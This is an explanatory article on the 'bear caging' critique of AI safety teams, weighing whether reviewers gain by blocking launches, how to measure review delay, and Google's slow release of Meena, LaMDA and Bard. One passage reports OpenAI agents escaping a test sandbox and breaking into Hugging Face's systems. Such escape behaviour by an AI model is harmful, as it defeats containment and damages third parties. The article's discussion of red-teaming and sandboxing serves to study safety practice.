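# The "bear caging" critique: whether AI safety teams build careers by blocking launches, and whether their review slows releases

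## What the critique claims and how a delay can be measured

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) check their models and products before releasing them, and two teams do most of this work. A safety team tests models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour and builds safeguards against it. A responsible-AI team, which many companies call an ethics team, assesses a product's effects on people, such as bias, loss of privacy and misuse. A product's launch review is the set of checks it must go through before release, whichever team runs them.

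"Bear caging" is an unfriendly name for the work of AI safety teams, in which the model is the bear and the safety team builds the cage. Critics say that because an unreleased product hurts nobody, the team can count each launch it blocks as a success, and its members earn promotions by blocking more. They say this delays the company's releases and keeps the public waiting for products that would have done some good.

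The critique rests on an argument about incentives. Reviewers can be blamed if a product they approved does harm, but they hear no complaint when they block a useful one, because hardly anyone can name the good it would have done. Economists have long made the same argument about drug regulators, who are blamed for approving harmful drugs but seldom for holding back good ones. This gives reviewers a motive to block launches. Whether they have the power to do so, and whether their employers reward them for it, are factual questions whose answers depend on the company.

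### The phrase

Searches did not find the first use of "bear caging" in this sense. The closest metaphor is about software security and comes from Alex Komoroske, a former Google product manager. On 2 April 2024, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted Komoroske's comparison of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to a trained circus bear that can make porridge in your kitchen. In his comparison, it is a marvel that the bear can do this at all, but it is still a wild animal and might ransack the place.

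Komoroske extended the comparison six days later in his notes, Bits and Bobs, under the title *A trained circus bear is an untrusted component* (2024). He argued that language models are gullible and that any text they take in can steer them. Making the bear itself trustworthy may be impossible, so the developer should put it in a cage and would then need to trust only the two together. The simplest cage is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program can break things without affecting anything outside.

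Much of the note discusses how big the cage should be. A cage that is too small leaves the bear no room to do better than anyone expected, but in one that is too big, the bear can destroy whatever the developer has left inside. The right size depends on how bad the worst outcome would be. Komoroske recommended cages, and he wrote nothing there about careers or launch dates. However, his worry about small cages resembles one part of the critique, that caution reduces usefulness.

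### Three claims, and a fourth that is separate

The critique joins three claims:

1. Safety and responsible-AI staff gain by blocking launches.
2. Launch review makes releases later than they would otherwise be.
3. The delay costs more than the harm it prevents.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. To support the first, which is about careers, a critic would need to compare the promotions, pay, or later jobs of staff who stopped launches with those of colleagues who let them through. Showing a motive to block launches is not enough, because staff also have motives not to block them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of technology workers tasked with bringing ethics into product development, found that they struggled to get ethics prioritised in workplaces centred on launches.

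The second claim is that safety review makes releases later. This can be true even if no reviewer gains anything from blocking a launch, because tests take time. And reviewers who hope to advance their careers by blocking launches may cause no delay if they have no authority to stop one or if they finish before the engineers do.

The third claim is about whether the reviewers' work does more good than harm. Someone could accept the first two claims and still think it does, if what the reviewers prevent is bad enough.

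People often confuse this critique with the charge that whole companies use safety talk to shut out their rivals. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* made that charge in September 2026, after a week in which OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and Dario Amodei, chief executive of its competitor Anthropic, called for slower development. Both had pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a sandbox during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The essay argues that audits, legal duties of care and resident evaluators all require lawyers and compliance staff, which the largest developers can afford. It also argues that none of these remedies deals with the engineering of sandboxes, where the July failure began, so preventing another such failure is probably not their main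 purpose.

The second step is weaker, since lawmakers and companies can propose an ill-fitting remedy in good faith. But even if the whole argument is right, it doesn't support the bear-caging critique, in which safety staff work against their employer's commercial interest. In AI Central's account, safety serves that interest, and the people who benefit are shareholders and executives. Evidence of lobbying therefore doesn't show who gets promoted inside a safety team or whether a launch was delayed.

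### How a launch review runs

Companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which are written policies on which capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. Companies seldom publish their internal launch procedures, so the outline below describes the usual process, not any one company's.

1. The product team fills in a risk questionnaire. It describes what the product does, who will use it, what data it handles and how somebody might misuse it. The answers determine how closely the reviewers look.
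2. The safety team tests the model. Part of this is red-teaming: testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, in order to find faults before users do. Outside testers sometimes take part.
3. Engineers fix the faults, for instance by training the model further, adding a filter or removing a feature. The testers then test again.
4. The reviewers write a recommendation: release, release on conditions, or hold. For a major model the company also prepares a system card, its published report on the model's tests and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card.
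5. An executive decides.
6. After release, staff monitor how people use the product, and the company can restrict or withdraw it.

In this outline the reviewers advise and the executive decides. This matters to the critique because reviewers who can only recommend a hold have no veto over a release. In March 2023, for example, Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance group, overruled a risk evaluation that members of her team had submitted, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Both the evaluation and the decision to overrule it came from within the responsible-AI function, so "the ethics team" had no single position to blame or praise.

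Outside testers are in no stronger a position. In the podcast *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez says that the people who tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, told the company they could not tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez argues for a slowdown and describes the exchange in one sentence, so her account is a partisan summary. If it is roughly right, the testers could raise concerns but could not block the release.

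A rule can block a launch even when no individual has the power to. Insurance Journal reported that Google scores products on their readiness for release, and that engineers had to reach 100 per cent in some categories, including child safety. Gennai told staff that fairness, the company's term for reducing bias, might need only 80 or 85 per cent. A required score of 100 works as a veto unless executives change it, while the fairness score was negotiable.

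Some products launch without review. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, the researcher Sanna Ali interviewed people who did ethics work in technology companies. These workers had to build relationships with product managers to get anything done, and products might go out without their input. A team in that position has to ask to review a product before it can delay the launch.

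Reviewers who dislike how their company handles launches can also leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He said he left because the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

### Measuring the delay

A review can take months and delay nothing. Whether it delays a release depends on what else is unfinished. Project planners speak of the critical path, the chain of unfinished tasks that sets the earliest possible release date, and a review holds up a release only when it lies on that path. The working definition here is:

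delay due to review = max(0, R − T)

R is the week in which the review finishes, including the executive's decision. T is the week in which the last of the other necessary tasks finishes. The "max(0, …)" sets the delay to zero when the review finishes before the other tasks, because finishing early does not bring the release forward.

Example (invented):

A company is preparing a chatbot. The engineers have the code ready in week 6 and the servers are ready in week 9, so T is 9. Without any review, the chatbot would come out that week.

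If the review ends in week 8, the delay is max(0, 8 − 9), which is zero. If it ends in week 12, the delay is max(0, 12 − 9), or three weeks.

The engineers may well see the delay differently. They finished in week 6, and in the second case they watched the reviewers work for another six weeks. They will remember a six-week delay and describe it that way to a journalist, although the review delayed the release by only three weeks. In the first case they waited two weeks for the reviewers, even though the review didn't delay the release at all.

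The same arithmetic limits how much time a company can save by hurrying its reviewers. If the longer review ends in week 10 instead of week 12, the chatbot comes out two weeks sooner. If the review ends in week 7, five weeks early, the chatbot comes out only three weeks sooner, because the servers still arrive in week 9.

The formula assumes that the review doesn't affect the other tasks, but in practice it often does. Rohin Shah, head of AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, explained why in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025. A company has to produce a single set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and run it on a single serving system. The resulting product has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and changing the process to improve one, such as safety, makes others worse in ways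 nobody anticipated.

Suppose, in the invented case, that the safety fix of week 12 makes the chatbot slow, and the engineers need until week 14 to speed it up. The release then moves from week 9 to week 14. The extra work belongs to the review, so R should be 14 and the delay five weeks. Anyone who looks only at the finishing dates will see a review that ended in week 12 and another task that ended in week 14, and will conclude that the review caused no delay. A similar error arises when the staff in charge of the servers hear that the review will last until week 12 and stop hurrying. The servers then arrive in week 12 as well, and the review again seems to have caused no delay. T has to be the date on which the other work would have finished without the review. People inside the company have to judge what would have happened, and they can disagree about it in good faith.

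Staged release also makes delay harder to measure, because companies now often give a model to selected users first and to everyone else later, or never. If the selected users get the chatbot in week 9 and the public gets it in week 12, the delay is zero for the first group and three weeks for the second, so a single figure can't describe both.

### What the time goes on

Complaints about review tend to put very different things under the one word "delay".

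Waiting for a reviewer is the easiest kind of delay to criticise, because the product sits in a queue and nobody learns anything about it. The cause is usually too few reviewers. The company can fix that by hiring more, but this conflicts with the view of critics who think there are already too many.

Testing time does produce knowledge. A company can shorten it, but past some point it will know less about what it is releasing.

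Time spent fixing a real fault is another kind of delay, because the review found the fault but didn't cause it. Without the review, the product would have launched earlier with the fault in it, so looking only at the release date makes the review seem worse than it was.

An outright refusal has no finishing date, so the formula can't measure the delay. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns its own researchers had raised, KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. The useful questions about a refusal are who made it and whether the product, or something like it, came out later. Both questions apply to Google's chatbot, which the company kept from the public until a rival had released one.

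Finally, some projects may never be proposed because an engineer expects a refusal. No launch date slips and no document records a block, so the critique could be right about a large loss that launch schedules would not show. The same lack of records makes confident claims hard to support. Interviews and abandoned drafts might show that this happens, but they could hardly show how much is lost.

The first three kinds can occur in one review, and then nobody can divide the blame neatly. Suppose the chatbot whose review ends in week 12 waits for a reviewer from week 6 to week 8, testing lasts until week 10, and fixing a fault takes the last two weeks. The total delay is three weeks. Without the queue, the review would end in week 10, saving two weeks. Removing only the fault would also save two weeks. So a critic can truthfully say that the queue added two weeks, and the head of the safety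 team can truthfully say that the engineers' fault added two weeks, even though the total delay was only three weeks.

### What a delay costs

Three weeks is a length of time and says nothing yet about the third claim. For that, let c be the cost of a week's delay and D the delay in weeks. Let p be the amount by which the review lowers the probability of some harm, and H the size of that harm in money. The review is worth its delay when

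p × H > c × D

Example (invented):

Suppose a review delays a launch by three weeks, each week of delay costs $10 million, and the harm the review is meant to prevent would cost $1 billion. The review then has to be worth more than $30 million to pay for itself. It is worth $50 million if it lowers the probability of the harm by five percentage points, but only $10 million if it lowers it by one.

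The value of p is hard to estimate because, from outside, a harm that the review prevented looks just like a harm that was never going to happen. c is easier to estimate, but only roughly, because part of the cost depends on competitors. According to Rodriguez, each week that one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Amodei has complained of "costly delays" at Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which gives no figure for them.

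The two sides of the inequality also affect different people. The company bears the losses from a delay, while much of the harm, if it comes, may fall on users or strangers. A review can therefore leave the company worse off and still benefit everyone else, so a critic who claims that a delay isn't worth it needs to say for whom.

### Why announcements seldom settle the matter

To measure the delay a review caused, an outsider needs to know when the review finished and when everything else would have been ready. Companies rarely publish either date. When a Google engineer claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot, LaMDA, was sentient, Google replied that LaMDA had been through 11 "distinct AI principles reviews", as ABC7 News reported in *No, Google's AI is not sentient*. That count doesn't show how long the reviews took. They might have held the chatbot up for a year, or run alongside other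 unfinished work and caused no delay.

Some of the tasks are outside the company's control. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that frontier developers, those that build the most capable models, also have to go through a voluntary review by the United States government. The details of that process are not public, so an outsider cannot tell when that review starts or ends. It is also unclear whether the formula should count it as review, which may add weeks to the measured delay, or as one of the other tasks, which may make the company's own review appear to cause no delay.

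Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 is unusually informative because Amodei gave both an old date and a new one. The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first large stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. But these dates don't show how long the release will be delayed, since a slow training run or a shortage of chips could still absorb the six weeks or add to them. There was also no finished product waiting for a reviewer's approval. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the decision, and that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend.

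ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and the Scripps News headline about pausing releases cover the same essay but describe separate measures. Scripps News gives six weeks for the training delay but no end date for the pause in the general release of new advanced models. A reader who confuses the two could wrongly conclude that a six-week release delay was announced.

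A company also chooses which reason to give for a delay. If safety work and servers are both running late, it may mention only safety because that sounds better. It may also blame the servers to avoid disclosing a safety problem. Its stated reason is evidence of what it wants people to believe, and only sometimes of what held up the launch. Better evidence comes from internal schedules, from staff who worked on the launch and know what else was unfinished, and from cases in which a company shortened or abolished a review while the rest of its process stayed the same.

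## Whether safety staff gain by blocking launches

### Why refusal can be the safe choice

According to the incentive argument, people blame a reviewer for approving a harmful product but seldom for holding back a harmless one. She also gains little from approving a good product, because the product team gets the credit.

Some simple algebra shows how far this could push her. Let q be her estimate of the probability that the product will do serious harm. Let B be what it costs her, in reputation and career, to have approved a harmful product, and K what it costs her to have held back a harmless one. She does better by holding the product whenever

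q × B > (1 − q) × K

which is the same as q > K / (B + K).

Example (invented):

For one reviewer, approving a harmful product is 99 times as bad as holding back a harmless one, so she holds any product with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm.

Her employer would lose $40 million from a harmful launch and $10 million from holding back a harmless product. It does better by holding a product back only when the probability of harm is above 10/(40 + 10), or 20 per cent.

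She therefore holds back every product with a risk between 1 and 20 per cent, although the company would profit on average from releasing them. She may sincerely believe she is just being careful. However, the company's 20 per cent threshold leaves out harm to people outside it. If a harmful launch also did $950 million of damage to them, the right threshold for the company and the public combined would be 10/(990 + 10), or 1 per cent, which happens to be the one she already uses.

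Drug regulators face the same incentive, but the law lets their agency keep a drug off the market, and they don't work for the manufacturer, so they risk little by annoying it. A reviewer inside a company may lack both advantages.

### What pulls the other way

In a technology company, the people a reviewer annoys may have much influence over her. The most important is usually the product manager, who sets a product team's priorities and prepares the product for release. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers, most of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in product roles across many industries. One manager, whom they call Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 37 per cent named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly.

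A manager whose promotion depends on a launch has a strong reason to resist a reviewer who could delay it. The reviewer also needs that manager's help. The ethics workers interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* sometimes had to ask product teams to pay for a fairness evaluation or a better dataset from the project's budget. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker at a large company, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

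Others described a risk to their own careers. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, said it was risky to call loudly for more brakes because the process had no place for brakes. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to find a problem just before a launch and have to tell the team to stop the launch, without the seniority to make such decisions or any protection if he did.

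These workers would put K much higher than the critic does. Suppose a product executive helps decide the next promotion of the reviewer in the example, so she suffers as much from holding back a harmless product as from approving a harmful one. K now equals B, and she holds a product only when harm is more likely than not. She approves products with a risk of harm between 20 and 50 per cent, which her employer would be better off holding. The formula can therefore produce a reviewer who is far too strict or far too lax, and we can't tell from the incentive argument which is more common.

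### Four accounts of what the teams do

The table sets out four accounts of this work and what each would lead an observer to expect.

| Account | What the staff do | What helps their careers | What happens when a problem threatens the launch date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockers | Find reasons to refuse | Stopping launches | The product waits |
| Advisers without power | Measure risks and report them to whoever decides | Little that they control; their jobs are insecure | The product ships, perhaps with small changes |
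| Builders of safeguards | Make the tests and filters that allow a product to go out | Products that ship and work well | They look for a fix that fits the date |
| Guardians of the firm | Protect it from lawsuits, regulators and bad press | Being useful to lawyers and executives | The product waits if the legal or public risk is serious, and otherwise ships |

One team can do all of this in the same month, so the accounts can overlap in describing its daily work. They differ most in the last column. The bear-caging critique holds only if the blocker account is right there and staff who delay the product do better afterwards than those who don't.

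### Who makes the final call

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 current or recent AI ethics workers at eight technology companies for their paper *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). They asked separately whether the workers had established their tools and procedures and whether this had changed any products. The workers could describe at length how they found and measured problems, but often knew little about what product teams then decided. "Ultimately, product makes the final call," Ahlawat and colleagues wrote. The workers had much less control over fixes, which may disrupt schedules in a way that measurement does not.

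An applied scientist at one of the companies joined a major launch to help reduce its risks. The team was told that it had three months before the product shipped and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". This company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. In another dispute, over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team saw that capability as an important selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system.

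Many of the interviewees did not want the final say. They thought their job was to give product teams accurate information, and that they lacked the background to weigh an ethical problem against cost and usefulness. The applied scientist was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should make the decision: "ultimately this is the right way for it to be done". Some staff negotiated a schedule for the product team to fix certain faults before the first release and the rest in later releases. Staff trying to build careers by blocking launches would be unlikely to offer this.

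At some companies in the study, however, reviewers did more than advise. These companies had compulsory release procedures, with several checkpoints and named people who had to approve each stage. Reviewers could require essential changes before a release and leave slower ones for later. A small minority of the interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* also said that projects were assessed at the start, and that products with a sensitive use went to a committee for approval.

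Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) studied committees of this kind in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, only five of them in the technology sector, and eight described a review board at their organisation. Five of the eight boards, three in health and two in finance, could stop a system from going into use. The one board at a technology company had no decision-making power.

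Approval times also varied widely. An interviewee in finance said that low-risk systems could be approved almost instantly and that complex ones took between two weeks and a month. One in health said that approval could take over a year for a system that worked with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. The critic has waits like these in mind, although they are more typical of hospitals and insurers than of companies that make chatbots. Eight boards are too few to show how often any industry gives reviewers a veto, but they do show that reviewers' power depends heavily on the organisation, so it's unsafe to assume that reviewers at a technology company have the same power as those at a bank.

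### Whether the work is good for a career

The broadest evidence on working conditions comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people in industry who do responsible-AI work or encounter it in their jobs. The researchers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched the main computer science databases and several others, and then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies of practitioners that used interviews, surveys or other empirical methods. The search ended in August 2025. Two of the researchers then sorted the findings into themes, which the whole group discussed and revised.

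More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Several of these papers may describe the same few employers, so the count doesn't show how many companies do this. The finding appears in studies from both 2019 and 2025, so it isn't limited to the field's early years.

Deng and colleagues describe understaffed teams working to timetables and budgets set by the product side. Evaluators who wanted to examine a system thoroughly often had time only for a superficial check. People arguing for work that would cost the company money or delay a launch frequently met resistance from their leaders. The review cites six studies for that last point, so the evidence about delayed launches is much thinner than the figure of 120 suggests.

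According to the findings, some roles offer little job security, especially those involving design, users and policy. Staff also burn out because they keep taking on work beyond their formal jobs. In some studies, practitioners said many of their colleagues avoided responsible-AI work and chose projects with more resources. If blocking launches reliably led to promotion, ambitious people would be trying to join these teams.

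Older interviews contain similar accounts. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off, either before the study or after their interviews, and one said that a team's work could be "wiped out overnight". Microsoft cut its own responsible-AI staff in the same period. One interviewee told Hadley and colleagues that responsible-AI staff were often among the first laid off because they scored badly on performance measures designed for people who write code. That is one person's account, and many engineers were also laid off in those years, so it can't establish that reviewers fared worse than everyone else.

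The review also found changes that weaken the account of these staff as advisers. In the earliest studies, responsible-AI work often depended on one enthusiastic employee, and developers discovered bias by accident. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialist jobs, compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards, and some large firms now require a product to meet a risk threshold before release. These changes give reviewers opportunities to delay a launch that they mostly lacked in 2019. Responsible-AI staff still report having far fewer people and less money than product teams.

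### What the staff do all day

Parker Barnes, a product manager for the safety of Google's Gemini models, and Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, a technical lead in the Gemini safety team, described their work in *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, a Google podcast for engineers. Gemini is Google's main family of AI models.

Before a launch, they said, the staff test the model as much as they can. Part of this is automated red-teaming, in which software tries many inputs on the model, including deliberate attacks and imitations of ordinary users. Since people can type anything, no test covers every case, and the staff expect to find more faults after the release.

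How quickly they can repair a fault depends on the method:

- To stop one known attack, they can block its exact wording. This is very quick, but a user who rephrases the request gets through.
- To change the model's behaviour more broadly, they can train it further. Even a small round of extra training takes weeks, mostly because people have to design it and prepare the data.
- Between these, Google has developed ways to train the model on a narrow problem in a couple of hours and deploy the change in another couple.

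The developers can also give the model written safety instructions, or have another language model check each answer against the rules before the user sees it. Barnes recommended that anyone using such a filter measure its false positives, the harmless answers it blocks by mistake. Staff can sample the blocked answers and count these mistakes, so for individual answers they can notice when something harmless is refused, which the incentive argument assumes nobody does. Nobody can do the same with launches, because there are few of them and a product that never came out leaves no record of how it would have behaved.

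Most of this is the work of people building safeguards for a product they expect to ship. A fault they can fix within hours of release is also a weaker reason to delay the release, unless the harm would be serious and immediate. Neither man described stopping a launch, though they would be unlikely to do so on a podcast published by their employer. Both thought the pace was too fast for them. Barnes said slower releases had left more time for thorough checks before a launch. Ferreira said safety researchers who might once have had two years for a project now had a few months, because their ideas had to be ready for the next model.

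Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed also saw themselves as helping to build products. Three product managers on ethics teams argued that too little investment in ethics was holding back innovation because it left the company without a safe and usable way to deploy its models. This may be partly salesmanship, since others in the study admitted that they presented ethical problems as questions of product quality to win over product teams. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a doctoral student called Kate said that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with such teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

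### When lawyers become involved

Staff who could not persuade a product team on ethical grounds often succeeded on legal ones. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that if a single lawyer declared something a regulatory requirement, that would override any amount of disagreement among executives. Another, who worked mainly on fairness, said that if the work would seriously harm the product's results, there was virtually no way to get it done without a near- or medium-term legal risk.

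Public embarrassment had a similar effect. During elections, periods of unrest or press scandals, executives temporarily gave the ethics staff more control and let them make more drastic changes to models. Some projects that began in a crisis continued afterwards. Deng and colleagues likewise found that the prospect of regulation was a powerful way to get companies to invest in responsible AI, and that practitioners often appealed to the company's reputation.

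All this fits the guardian account well. It also changes whom the critic should blame for a delay. If a launch waits because a lawyer fears a lawsuit, the ethics reviewer may have raised the concern, but the decision rests on the lawyer's authority and the company's interest in avoiding a penalty. Promoting fewer reviewers who refuse approval would not remove the legal risk.

The guardian role also interferes with the reviewers' original purpose. Some staff complained that legal compliance had taken over their team's goals and left little time for other work, such as explaining to users how a system reached its decisions. The company may then release a product that is legally safe but still bad for the people who use it.

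### The critic's reply

A critic can fairly object that most of this evidence comes from safety staff themselves. Someone who enjoys blocking launches is unlikely to tell a sympathetic academic about it, and people in many jobs feel less powerful than they look to others. A reviewer who loses every argument may still delay the product team by three weeks, which the engineers will remember even if she mainly remembers that the executive overruled her.

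The way researchers found their interviewees adds to the doubt. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* is based on 25 interviews, although the team contacted more than 150 people. Many of the others refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually unhappy with their employers, or freer to speak because they had already left. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer deliberately included people who had done the work at any time in the previous three years, which made their sample more likely to include former employees with a grievance.

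The large review has these problems too, because the studies it covers have them. Of its 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people in each. Only three used contextual inquiry, which involves observing people at work, and only two were controlled experiments. All nine reviewers had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, and five of them worked at Microsoft Research. Their experience probably helped them find the papers, but nobody from outside the field chose the themes.

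These interview studies also don't measure delay, and they were not designed to collect the dates needed to calculate it. Most of them cover responsible-AI teams and ordinary products, not the safety teams and most capable models involved in the 2026 disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nothing in the review is recent enough to cover those disputes.

### What product managers say

Product managers have the opposite interest. They would be eager to say so if reviewers regularly stopped their launches, and some do complain. Jae described a manager who wants a promotion but can't get one because she can't ship her product. Jae added that stopping people from shipping without telling them how to proceed is a disaster for the company. Another manager, Peter, spoke of "so much bureaucracy before something goes to market". Product teams in the other studies resented ethics staff who told them what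 was right on their own platform, or feared that a fairness fix would make their models less accurate.

Late reviews are a common source of friction. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought product teams were mostly angry about major suggestions that arrived near the end of a project. He believed involving ethics workers earlier would remove much of this anger, and asked why teams came to the ethics review so late. A review that starts early can finish while other work is still under way, so it is much less likely to lie on the critical path than one that starts late.

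Seven of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said their organisations saw responsible-AI governance as a way of losing money, because it added friction or slowed development. Together with the managers' complaints, this is decent evidence that review sometimes delays products, but it doesn't show that reviewers gain from the delays. The managers complain about rules, unclear instructions and bad timing, and a badly organised review could produce all three even if every reviewer wanted the launch to succeed.

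Other managers seem to have had little contact with these reviewers. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI or ethics team at their company. A director called Siva, at a company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racially biased algorithms, said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that a small team could not possibly audit every product. This is a tiny sample, but the people who run launches would surely be more familiar with a team that controlled them.

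The product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as guardrails, upholding standards set by more senior people. Earlier studies had portrayed product managers as gatekeepers because ethics workers and engineers often saw them that way. The interviewed managers could check a model's answers or protect private data on their own initiative, but they needed the organisation's backing to run an audit or delay a release. Some, including Peter, assumed that another team had already made sure the product was responsible. When ethics staff say that product managers decide, and some product managers assume another team already has, a company can release a risky product without anyone having approved the risk.

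The survey also found that respondents who reported that their senior leaders were committed to responsible AI had about two to four times the odds of reporting each of eight responsible practices. Those with a company policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of reporting adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming. The paper's summary overstates this as up to fourteen times more likely, because a ratio of odds above one always exceeds the corresponding ratio of probabilities. The survey also can't establish that the policies caused the testing, and only about half of the respondents called themselves product managers. Even so, one would expect this pattern if reviewers and managers both do roughly what their executives support.

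### How companies measure a reviewer's success

Testing the career claim would require records of pay and promotion, which none of the four interview studies collected. The closest available substitute is a few of their findings on what organisations count when they judge this work.

Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which some practitioners were appraised partly on how well they documented a model's performance. This rewards thorough documentation whether or not the product ships. *Minimum Viable Ethics* reports that some teams tried sharing targets with the product teams they worked with, which would give reviewers a direct interest in the product's success.

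Almost all the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed found it hard to say what success would mean for a review board. A health board counted its approvals and the problems it had caught before deployment. A finance board, which could refuse a system, judged itself by the absence of public failures. That measure comes closest to the incentive the critics describe, because a system the board refuses cannot fail in public. The technology company's board could not refuse systems and had not yet decided how to measure its success.

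## Google: a chatbot held back, then faster launches

Google had a working chatbot by January 2020 but did not open one to the public until March 2023, almost four months after OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT. This is the strongest example that critics of safety review have. Google's executives cited the company's ethical rules when they decided not to release the chatbot, and the two engineers who had pushed hardest for a release left to start their own company.

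### From Meena to Bard

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google-owned YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project around 2018. Google published its AI principles that year, seven rules that include limiting unfair bias and testing for safety. Nobody outside the company saw the chatbot until 2020, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a republished Wall Street Journal report from March 2023.

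Google announced the chatbot, then called Meena, on 28 January 2020. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) described a test in which paid online workers chatted with Meena and rival chatbots, and marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense after almost any remark, so it doesn't count as specific. The average of the two percentages was 79 per cent for Meena and 86 per cent for people.

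In the same January 2020 post, they wrote that Google was not offering outsiders a demonstration for now because of difficulties with safety and bias. The company was still weighing whether to give the trained model to researchers, and might do so "in the coming months".

The team wanted at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, an earlier language model that it gave to researchers before the public. Google's leadership rejected the proposal because the chatbot didn't meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, said Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020. Nemade had direct knowledge of the project, but he had also supported the rejected proposal. A Google spokesman was less specific, saying that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

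Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design behind modern language models, then joined the project. The team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to let outside researchers use it, to build it into the Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives would not approve the demonstration. In May 2021, chief executive Sundar Pichai played two prerecorded LaMDA conversations at Google's annual conference. De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year and founded Character, a chatbot company.

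Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, said the company dropped the plan when his conclusions caused controversy inside Google. His account gives him a central role, and nobody else has publicly confirmed it. In August 2022, Google let consumers try a limited version of LaMDA through an experimental app, AI Test Kitchen.

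OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Pichai declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March.

| From | To | Gap in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Meena announced, 28 January 2020 | ChatGPT released, 30 November 2022 | 148 |
| ChatGPT released, 30 November 2022 | Bard opened, 21 March 2023 | 16 |
| Meena announced, 28 January 2020 | Bard opened, 21 March 2023 | 164 |

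The 164 weeks are an upper limit on the delay from review, because Bard was a different and more capable product than Meena. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product safe for daily use. If he was right, a public chatbot needed much more work after January 2020, and only the time after that work was finished would count as delay.

The request for a limited release is easier to judge. The team already had a working model in January 2020, and a demonstration for researchers or a few consumers would have needed much less additional work. Google first offered consumers a restricted version in August 2022, so its caution delayed a limited release by up to 31 months.

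### Who refused

In every account, executives were responsible for the refusals. Nemade blamed Google's leadership, and the people who told the Wall Street Journal about the later requests blamed executives, who said at least once that the program fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. None of them named the person who first turned Meena down or said that an ethics reviewer had stopped it.

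Pichai's own actions are the best evidence of who had the power to decide on a launch. When De Freitas and Shazeer were preparing to leave, he personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. If reviewers below him had been the only obstacle, he could have offered, as chief executive, to overrule them.

Google also had a panel of executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council. Its members included Jeff Dean, the head of research, and Kent Walker, the chief legal officer. The council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared and reviewed Google's plans for upcoming AI products, according to a New York Times report republished by Khaleej Times. It is not publicly known whether the same council had refused Meena.

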